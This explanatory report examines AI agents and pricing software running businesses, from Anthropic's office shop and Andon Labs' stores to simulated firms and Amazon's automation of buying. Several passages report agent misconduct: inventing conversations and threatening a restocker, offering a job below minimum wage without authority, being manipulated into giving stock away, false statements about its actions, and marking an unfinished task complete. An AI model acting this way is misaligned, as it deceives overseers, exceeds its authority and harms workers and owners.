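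A firm also needs to trace results back to decisions. With internal prices, it can record every charge and see, for example, that the hamper price rose by £5 because the delivery charge rose by £10. A single neural network leaves no such record, though the firm can change one input and see whether the decision changes. Zeng and colleagues save the state of their simulated company together with the agents' messages, so they can replay any moment with a different decision. A real firm can't replay its market, so it would need a good simulation or a randomised test to learn what would have happened at another price.

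### Optimisers that belong to someone else

A firm can make its own departments exchange prices, but another company can refuse or lie about its costs. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) extends consensus planning to suppliers who want to keep their costs private.

In one example, a retailer needs 100 units and would like 40 sent to one warehouse and 60 to another. This plan costs the retailer $220 and the supplier $610. If the supplier sends 10 and 90 instead, the retailer's costs rise to $250 but the supplier's fall to $460, so together they save $120. The supplier pays the retailer $30 to cover its extra cost, plus a fee. With a fee of $50, the retailer ends up $50 better off and the supplier $70.

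The supplier has no reason to lie, because the payment for each plan depends only on the retailer's costs, and misstating its own costs could only get it a plan that suits it less well. It never has to reveal those costs, since its software only reports which plan the supplier would prefer at given prices. But the retailer both runs the calculation and takes part in it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this may make the system less credible, and show that a retailer could collect more by overstating the value of its usual orders. Amazon tried the method for nine weeks with a large manufacturer. Amazon Science's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* calls the pilot successful and reports cost savings, but gives no figure.

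Google and Meta don't offer advertisers an exchange like this, so a firm has to pass on its internal prices through the controls it has. At the best price of £73.33, one more hamper costs £20 to make and £26.67 to deliver, which leaves £26.67. The firm should report this remainder to the advertising platform as the value of a sale. If it reported the full price, the platform's bidder would pay up to 2.75 times what each viewer is worth to the firm. The firm would still have to test different budgets to learn what one more sale would cost in advertising.

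## How well do AI agents run a whole business?

Most of the evidence on AI agents that run several business functions at once comes from very small or simulated businesses. Agents have run office vending machines, a gift shop and a café, deciding what to stock, what to charge and what to tell customers. People did the physical work and often approved the spending.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

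In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages on Slack. Anthropic told it to make a profit and not run out of money.

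Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, ran the experiment with Anthropic. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The agent's email tool couldn't send real messages, so the employees also played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The customers were real, but they worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes, which became a craze after an employee jokingly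 asked for a tungsten one. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked the agent into discounts. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. On a snack that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When one employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An ordinary pricing program with a minimum price equal to cost could not have sold the cubes at a loss, whatever customers said.

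On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find somebody else to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. A stock-ordering formula can also make serious errors, but it can't invent conversations or threaten to replace a supplier.

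### A second attempt with better tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic told it to check costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this check among the most effective changes.

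A chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash was less useful. It set sales targets, and under its rules all financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Store credits doubled and refunds tripled, and a refund loses more revenue than a discount because it gives up the item's whole price. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite Seymour Cash.

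Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other. Some nights they exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which took on designing and ordering T-shirts and other branded goods, leaving Claudius to sell food and drink.

The agents still accepted bad deals. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions in January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the employee the difference if the market price was higher, and receive it if the price was lower. This is a bet on the price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. Claudius also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage,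 though it had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the vending machine went bankrupt after the journalists manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

Claudius could set prices on its own, but it never had access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and got the agents out of some of the agreements they had made. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and its employees had grown tired of asking for discounts.

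### Shops with rent and wages

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Unlike the office fridge, they have to pay rent and wages. At each one, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer communications and logistics (Fortune, 2026). A team of agents like this is one way to build a merged system, and here it serves real customers, though on a tiny scale.

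The San Francisco shop is called Andon Market and its agent is called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent handles hiring, stock, pricing, customers and suppliers. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes in the work schedule. It also placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including one for candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

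By September the shop had $60,000 left, according to a report from the news site SFGate quoted on Slashdot. It had spent $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate the rest would last another seven and a half months, until about a third of the way through the lease. Part of the $40,000 probably went on one-off opening costs, so the shop may last longer. SFGate also reported that sales were far below the cost of running the language model. A conventional ordering formula costs almost nothing to run, so an agent has to make noticeably better decisions just to cover the cost of running it.

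SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon. Although a human clerk stood nearby, he had to order a soda by telephone from Luna, the AI agent, which misheard "Olipop" as "lollipop". He wrote that people rubber-stamp every decision Luna makes.

The clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he almost feels as if he runs the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores an instruction to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna, the AI manager, has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Part of the shop's reliability therefore comes from the clerk's judgment about which instructions to follow, and someone who looked only at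 Luna's instructions would miss this.

In August several outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written. But according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs.

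The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), says that Luna, which ran on Anthropic and Google models, made false statements about its actions, watched staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's visit.

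### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona read the lease, listed the necessary permits and deadlines, and hired two baristas. In its first 14 days the café took in more than $4,000. Mona sold 300 coffees for $952 to one customer who wanted to give them away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

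Those sales were modest. The café started with more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, and spent much of it on setting up. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put sales since mid-April at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. The two special deals together brought in $1,269. Both buyers may have been paying partly for the publicity of dealing with an AI-run café, and a second such café nearby would find fewer customers like them.

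Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the café's first stock orders. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes were spoiling. In both cases the purchasing decision took no account of what the kitchen could do, although one system was in charge of everything, which shows that putting several functions under one agent does not ensure that it will connect them.

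Both businesses were still losing money in September, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post. Andon Labs blames high rents and wages, says the agents' work has improved with each better model, and expects the businesses to become profitable eventually. It may be right, but nobody is running a similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison. Many new shops lose money at first, so the losses alone can't show that an agent is worse than an ordinary owner.

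### From real shops to simulated ones

A simulation can run the same business many times with different managers, so their results can be compared. Andon Labs began with one called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In late 2024 the models could hardly carry out several actions in a row, and one tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. In May 2025, according to technews, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human result in the simulation. The best models did not run real vending machines at a profit until about the end of 2025.

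AI agents succeeded in the simulation roughly half a year before they succeeded with a similar real business, and an ordinary shop run by an agent was still losing money after that. Simulations usually leave out some of what hurt the real businesses, such as customers who make up stories to get free goods. They are more useful for comparing models and finding recurring mistakes than for predicting what a business will earn.

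### MiniCorp's chief executive and its staff

Zeng and colleagues built MiniCorp, a simulated online shop whose agents all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their roles include supply chain, demand, quality engineering and chief executive. All the agents can query the same business records, but each may propose only certain kinds of action. The chief executive agent decides each week which proposals go ahead.

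The agents handled 30,248 work items, of which 58% were unfinished from the week before, 31% came from a colleague's message, and 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. Zeng and colleagues consider this mix realistic because most office workers also start the week with old tasks and other people's requests. But it could equally mean that the company had a large backlog.

The chief executive refused 29% of proposals on stock and logistics and 25% of those on advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those on quality problems, which usually cost little to act on. Nobody had told it to be stricter about spending. It refused proposals more often than Seymour Cash, which refused about one request in nine. These percentages don't show whether it was right to refuse.

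In one case, the supply agent found that 19 products listed for sale were out of stock, and asked the demand agent to take them down. The demand agent replied with detailed data and marked the task as complete, but left all 19 listed. This would be hard to spot in a real firm, because a manager reading the task list would see a request, an answer and a completed job. Optimisers linked by internal prices are less exposed to this problem, because the price enters the next calculation directly, without an agent having to act on a message.

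### Advertising at a loss

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the agents would spend money now for a benefit later. A new product appears low in MiniCorp's search results because it has no sales history, and it struggles to get sales because it appears low. Advertising can break this circle, but at first it costs more than it earns. In one run, the researchers told the chief executive and the advertising and finance agents to tolerate early losses. In another run, with the same starting point, they gave no such guidance. These are the results after 26 weeks:

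| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About $1,700 | About $50 |
| Revenue | About $31,000 | Under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The company without guidance hardly traded. Its caution made sense over a short period, because in a separate check of the simulated market, each extra dollar of advertising brought back only 53 cents before the check ended. People had to tell the agents to look further ahead, much as an owner chooses the objective for a conventional optimiser.

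The guided company's success is also less certain than its revenue suggests. There was only one run of each kind, and the company's profit was about 6% of sales before deducting refunds, unsold stock and overheads, so it may not have made money.

The agents discovered one useful practice by themselves. They compared search and sales reports and rewrote product titles to include phrases buyers were using. After one such change, weekly sales of a charger rose from 91 to 189 at the same price.

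In another set of tests, the researchers created ten problems, such as a supplier with many defective products, and ran each one twice for eight weeks. The company proposed and approved the right response in 11 of the 20 runs. Two of those 11 runs involved seasonal dips in demand, where the right response was to leave prices and advertising alone, and the agents did so only because they were deadlocked.

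Some of the other results depended on one agent noticing what another had missed. When six products were wrongly switched off as out of stock, the supply agent saw the mistake but had no authority to switch them back on. It wrote to the demand agent, which had the authority and the data but had been planning to work on something else. The company did not replace the supplier of defective products in either run. When it had four urgent problems at once, it worked on the most conspicuous one and neglected the one that was getting worse.

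### A cereal factory and its rivals

*ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cereal maker with 12 products and three sales channels, so it includes production, which a vending machine or a gift shop doesn't have. In each of six rounds of 30 simulated days, a model makes the pricing, production, purchasing, marketing and finance decisions. The factory has limited capacity, ingredients take time to arrive, and the company can run short of cash.

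Six models played the same 100 problems in two settings. In one, each model competed against five rivals that followed fixed rules. In the other, the six models competed against one another. The table gives the average value of the company at the end, in millions:

| Model | Against fixed rules | Against the other models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252 | 235 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 206 | 187 |
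| GPT-5.5 | 186 | 195 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 177 | 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 169 | 264 |

Gemini had the lowest average when it competed against fixed rules, coming last on 22 of the 100 problems, but the highest when it competed against the other models, where it never came last. The two settings had the same winner on only 21 problems, barely more than the 17 or so expected from picking one of the six models at random each time. A firm that tests agents against today's competitors could therefore choose one that turns out to be a poor choice once those competitors adopt agents too. However, Zhang and colleagues tried only one group of six competing models, and another group might have produced a different winner.

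The models often planned production that the factory couldn't carry out. The simulator skipped 3,761 production items, about one for every two rounds a model played, because the factory lacked machine capacity or materials or the batch was the wrong size. Zhang and colleagues caution that many of these may reflect ambitious planning for a busy factory rather than carelessness. In another 275 cases, the model's answer was missing or unreadable, so the simulator used a default decision.

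When a plan was impossible, the simulator automatically chose what to drop and which customers would have to wait. In a real factory, somebody would have to make that choice, so the final scores partly reflect the simulator's corrections as well as the models' decisions. An agent could avoid many of these failures by passing its plan to a scheduling optimiser before committing to it. The scores also compare the models only with one another, not with a human manager.

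### Fifteen models with $80,000 each

A team at Alibaba built *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a test with a stronger standard for judging performance. It gives a model $80,000 to run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The model chooses products and suppliers, sets prices, buys advertising, answers buyers and applies for permission to trade in each country. The products, supplier prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. Demand, tariffs and competitors change during the run, and unsold stock counts for less than its full value at the end.

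Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with the highest average, $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 with the lowest, $20,856. About half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run. These six show the range of behaviour:

| Model | Stock bought, as a share of starting capital | Average margin on orders | Share of stock sold | Average fines |
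|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 199% | 52% | 66% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 167% | 39% | 94% | Under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 150% | 49% | 76% | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 33% | 72% | $6,200 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 22% | 18% | 55% | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 12% | 39% | About $51,800 |

A figure above 100% in the first column means that the model reinvested money from its sales. Gemini charged high prices and sold more slowly, while GPT-5.6 Sol took lower margins and sold nearly everything. Qwen left most of its money unused. Claude Opus 4.8 won orders from 84% of the buyers who contacted it, the best result of any model, but its shop did far less well overall. A firm that tested it only on customer service would have overestimated its ability to run the rest of the business.

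The fines were for selling in a country without the required approvals. MiniMax M2.5's fines equalled almost 90% of its average loss. A guardrail that blocked sales until the approvals arrived would have prevented the fines, but the shop would also have lost the income from those sales.

The strongest models wrote programs to help run the shop. Gemini's program calculated the full cost of delivering each product to each country, and undercut competitors only if a margin of at least 15% remained. MiniMax M2.5's pricing program charged the same price for a product in every country, even though the model had identified that costs differed between them. In one run, 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than they cost to supply.

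Pan and colleagues also wrote fixed strategies by hand, using only information that the models could see. The best of these finished with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It was a conventional merged system that kept estimates of demand and profit for different products and markets, updated them from sales and public data, and used the same estimates to set prices, advertising, stock orders and spending. The comparison somewhat favours this program, because its designers had also built the market and knew what mattered there, an advantage they would not have in a real market.

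Still, several other hand-written strategies beat most of the models, so the result does not depend on one lucky design. Pan and colleagues also checked that sensible behaviour earned more. For example, choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude alternatives (buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest products). The high scores are therefore less likely to have come from quirks of the simulation.

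Rankings in one simulation don't always carry over to another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best against fixed rivals in ERPBench, while the related DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the weakest models in Business Arena. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are newer than the models tested and could do considerably better. The simulated shop is easier to operate than a real one because its agents use purpose-built software tools and never have to update a live website or deal with a customer through an ordinary inbox.

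### Buying a company for an AI to run

Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported in July that the startup Skyfall AI wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million. Its AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people gradually withdrew. Skyfall had previously tested the system on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running a theme park.

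Unlike the other real tests, Skyfall's plan would use a business with an earlier record under human managers. But Skyfall says it aims to double the company's revenue in six months, and revenue is a poor measure of success. An AI could raise sales by cutting prices, as the marmalade maker could, or by spending heavily on advertising, and leave the company less profitable. If Skyfall bought a software company, the test would also provide little evidence about manufacturing or moving goods.

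In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses for its own shops, according to Slashdot. Customers will be able to hand a business over to agents with email, a telephone, a web browser and access to a bank account. If many firms try it, their results would cover far more kinds of business than Andon Labs could run itself, though firms that fail may be less willing to publish theirs.

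Claims of full autonomy should also be checked against who controls access to money. Listen's "zero-person company" relied on people to open accounts and approve spending, so people were still involved in the decisions that could cost the most.

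## How do people leave the loop, and are decisions better without them?

Andon Labs could design its shops around an AI agent from the first day, but an established firm has to take decisions away from the people who already make them. Amazon did this over several years, mostly with forecasting and pricing software rather than language models, and former employees have described the process in unusual detail.

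### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon employed *vendor managers* to buy goods from brands. The vendor manager for Tide detergent worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated a price and placed the order. In 2012, Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Staff called the attempt to automate the buying Project Yoda.

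Ralf Herbrich, who became Amazon's director of machine learning that November, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products. They failed on products that customers bought only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those Amazon had achieved with people in charge.

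When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the software vendor managers used for ordering. Managers could at first follow or ignore them. In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and senior leaders soon set high targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave entirely to the software.

Overrides were easy at first. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could order extra stock that the program would not have ordered. But Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Staff had to justify each one, and the push to automate made them reluctant to try. Some overrides also needed permission from the manager of the whole product category. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that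 management gradually took even the orders for big holidays away from vendor managers. She considered those orders central to a buyer's job.

The software then took over part of the negotiating. From about 2016, a handbag maker that wanted to run a short promotion logged into a portal instead of calling its vendor manager. The portal determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many bags it would buy. Kantrowitz found that forecasting, pricing, purchasing and stock planning eventually ran partly or wholly without people, and that Amazon had partly automated marketing and negotiation too. Neither account describes these programs as optimizing for one objective, so Amazon may have taken people out of several functions without merging those functions into one system.

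### What happened to the buyers

The vendor managers who stayed worked more like auditors. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a manager who once handled a few hundred products might now handle 10,000 to 100,000, though Amazon said these numbers were only an illustration. When an order looked wrong, the manager had to find out which of the program's inputs had caused it.

In one case the forecasting system produced no predictions for some basic clothes, including white socks. Herbrich thought white socks should be easy to forecast, so he ordered a review of the data. The review found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or odd spellings of the same colours. The forecasts recovered after Amazon standardised the labels. Correcting the sock orders one at a time would have left the fault in every other product with a misspelt colour.

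Amazon (2020) describes the programme's purpose as moving people to new work, not eliminating jobs. Many vendor managers did become product or program managers elsewhere in the company. But TheWrap reports that one former employee told Kantrowitz some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Automation was probably not the only cause. Amazon's marketplace, where outside sellers choose their own stock and prices, overtook the retail team's sales in 2015 and needed far fewer staff.

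Later job cuts are hard to interpret. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, but Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, said it was unclear whether AI was the reason. A second large round followed in January 2026 (Retail TouchPoints, *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift*). The October 2026 cuts were smaller but mainly affected the stores division (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service, seller support and retail engineering among the teams affected. Amazon cut about 300 more jobs in the stores team in December (James, 2026, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*).

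Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce within a few years. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reports that the company denies AI is behind the latest cuts. Amazon has continued to automate, and in 2025 it introduced DisputeGPT, which reduces the manual work of settling disputes with suppliers, according to SPS Commerce's *Inside Amazon’s AI-Driven Supply Chain and What It Means for Vendors*. But Amazon doesn't publish the share of orders or prices that go through without human intervention, and its headcount is a poor substitute for that figure.

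### Getting there without deciding to

Amazon's leaders chose their targets deliberately. At one meeting about the targets, an employee asked whether the staff were working themselves out of a job. People laughed, and the presenter eventually said yes, more or less. But a firm could also remove people from its decisions without anybody proposing it, because each step is reasonable given the one before. Showing buyers a forecast does no harm, since they can ignore it. If the forecasts turn out more accurate than the buyers, it makes sense to ask buyers to accept most of them unchanged. If the remaining overrides lose money on average, it makes sense to ask for a reason for each one. Once overrides are rare, paying somebody to look at every order seems wasteful.

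The evidence on whether decisions are better without people gets worse as people leave the loop. While buyers still place their own orders, the firm can compare their results with the program's. After the firm sets a target for untouched decisions, a low override rate may mean only that overriding has become a nuisance. When nobody orders by hand, the firm has no human results to compare with the program's unless it deliberately keeps some manual orders.

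People can also lose the information that made their overrides useful. The vendor manager heard about the advertising campaign because the brand used to call her. After the portal replaced the call, she knew little that the program didn't, so her overrides became less useful and the case for removing them grew stronger. Adding a field for upcoming campaigns to the portal would solve this particular problem, but somebody has to realize the field is needed.

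### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a firm makes a million operational decisions a day and wants a person to approve each one. Alibaba's ordering network covers over a million combinations of product and warehouse, so the number is realistic for a large retailer. At one minute per decision, review takes a million minutes. A reviewer who works eight hours has 480 minutes, so the firm needs:

1,000,000 / 480 ≈ 2,083 reviewers

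If each reviewer costs £160 a day, review costs 33p per decision and about £122 million a year. If reviewers improve one decision in a thousand, each improvement must be worth more than £333 to cover the cost of review. An improved decision about a bank loan may be worth that much, but one about jars of marmalade is very unlikely to be.

When an algorithm makes too many decisions for people to check carefully, firms spend less time on each decision or review fewer of them. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices and category managers can override them. An average product category has about 39,000 products, so one person who spent a minute on each would need 81 working days, and the algorithm sets new prices every week. According to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), other managers then approve the overrides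 in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country.

If the program refers only 1% of its million decisions to people, 21 reviewers can give each one a minute, or 104 can give them five minutes each. But the program has to identify its own doubtful decisions, which is difficult.

A quicker check is to review a random sample. One person can look at 400 decisions in under seven hours, and if 5% of the program's decisions are wrong, the sample will usually give an error rate within about two percentage points of that. Sampling is good at finding common errors like misspelt colours, but if a single decision in the million is disastrous, the sample has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of including it.

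### Do overrides make money?

The most direct evidence comes from firms that let people override a program in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car-parts retailer. A program recommended which slow-selling parts to remove from which stores, and the retailer's buyers, called merchants, could overrule it and keep a part. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the program in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

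The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lost money on parts whose sales were steady or falling, but made money on parts whose sales were growing. A program that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know that a popular car is just reaching the age when that part wears out.

A later experiment found the opposite on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a chain of spare-parts shops where merchants could change the sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide what to stock. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with using the unchanged forecast.

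The results may differ because merchants changed the final decision in the first experiment and an input in the second. A merchant who expects a part to sell well can raise the forecast and leave the calculation to the algorithm, which is better at it. This resembles the division of labour that Herbrich described at Amazon. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, and the first covered only parts that the program had marked for removal, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of changing an input rather than the final decision.

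The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The fifth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for 97% of the benefit from merchants' changes to the forecasts, according to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. For some low-margin products, the changes reduced profit. Merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products in both the high-margin and the low-margin half, so they did not focus on the products where their changes helped most. A firm could keep nearly all the benefit by letting merchants adjust forecasts only for the fifth of products with the highest margin.

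The merchants cut the average squared error of forecasts for growing products by about 60%, but these products were only 3% of the range. They made almost no difference to the error for established products.

A person who knows something the program doesn't can still make its forecast worse. Suppose the program forecasts sales of 100 jars and the true figure will be 120. The shopkeeper has heard about a village fair, so she raises the forecast. Any increase of less than 40 jars brings it closer to the truth, but an increase of 50 makes it worse, even though she was right about the fair. Kesavan and colleagues derive a general version of this condition, in which the person's changes must cancel more of the program's error than they add through their own inaccuracy. The changes in this experiment met that condition.

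### Price overrides at Zalando

Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, tested price overrides in two experiments. Zalando's algorithm picks a discount for each product in each country. Category managers follow fashion closely and can spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they can only lower the algorithm's price, and they always propose the same discount in every country.

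In the first experiment, the company predicted how much each override would change its profit margin and took the half with the worst predictions. It then blocked a random selection of those for 15 days, without telling the managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered the whole range and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. The table shows what happened to products with a blocked override, compared with similar products whose override went ahead:

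| | Only the worst-looking overrides | All kinds of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No clear change |

The 237% rise was from a low base because the managers' discounts had left some of these products losing money. In the second experiment, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. Blocking the half of overrides that looked better reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to raise it, but that increase could have been due to chance.

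Zalando could therefore do better by filtering the overrides than by accepting or blocking all of them. On average, the program's ranking of the overrides predicted the real results fairly well. This is a little surprising, because the program ranks overrides using its own forecasts and might be expected to block the most valuable ones, where the manager knows something the forecasts leave out. Two weeks is a short test for a fashion retailer, though, because a discount that loses money this week may still be sensible if it clears coats that will be nearly worthless in spring.

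### Changing a forecast by hand

Planners in many firms routinely adjust a computer's forecast before the firm orders stock. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that these adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

Large adjustments tend to help more than small ones, probably because planners need a real reason to make a large change, while small changes are often just tinkering. Reductions also tend to help more than increases. Fildes and Goodwin attribute some unhelpful adjustments to optimism and to overreacting to a big error in the previous forecast.

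*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, recommends limiting adjustments, requiring written reasons for them and checking afterwards whether they helped. By that standard, Amazon's demand for a justification was good practice. But a form that takes ten minutes deters useful overrides as well as useless ones, and the firm can learn which kind it has been losing only through the follow-up check.

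People are most useful when they know about something missing from the data, such as a sales campaign, a new product or a closed road. They can also catch absurd errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing that once offered thousands of products at a penny each and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices would have stopped the sale, but so would a minimum price. Automatic limits like this protect better against errors that somebody has foreseen, so people are more useful for catching unforeseen ones.

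### People and AI on the same decision

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from a program. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. The paper measured differences with *Hedges' g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

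People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, it would have been better to use only the better one. The losses came in tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most operational decisions do. The combination seemed to help with creative tasks such as writing, but the evidence for this was weak.

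The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers, who used an AI of equal accuracy in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
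| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently also tell when the AI had got one wrong, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell when the AI was wrong, and overruled it when it was right.

People also count the same evidence twice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research on radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight and forgot that it came from the same scan they were looking at. Similarly, if the program has already raised its forecast because sales rose last week, a shopkeeper may raise it again for the same reason.

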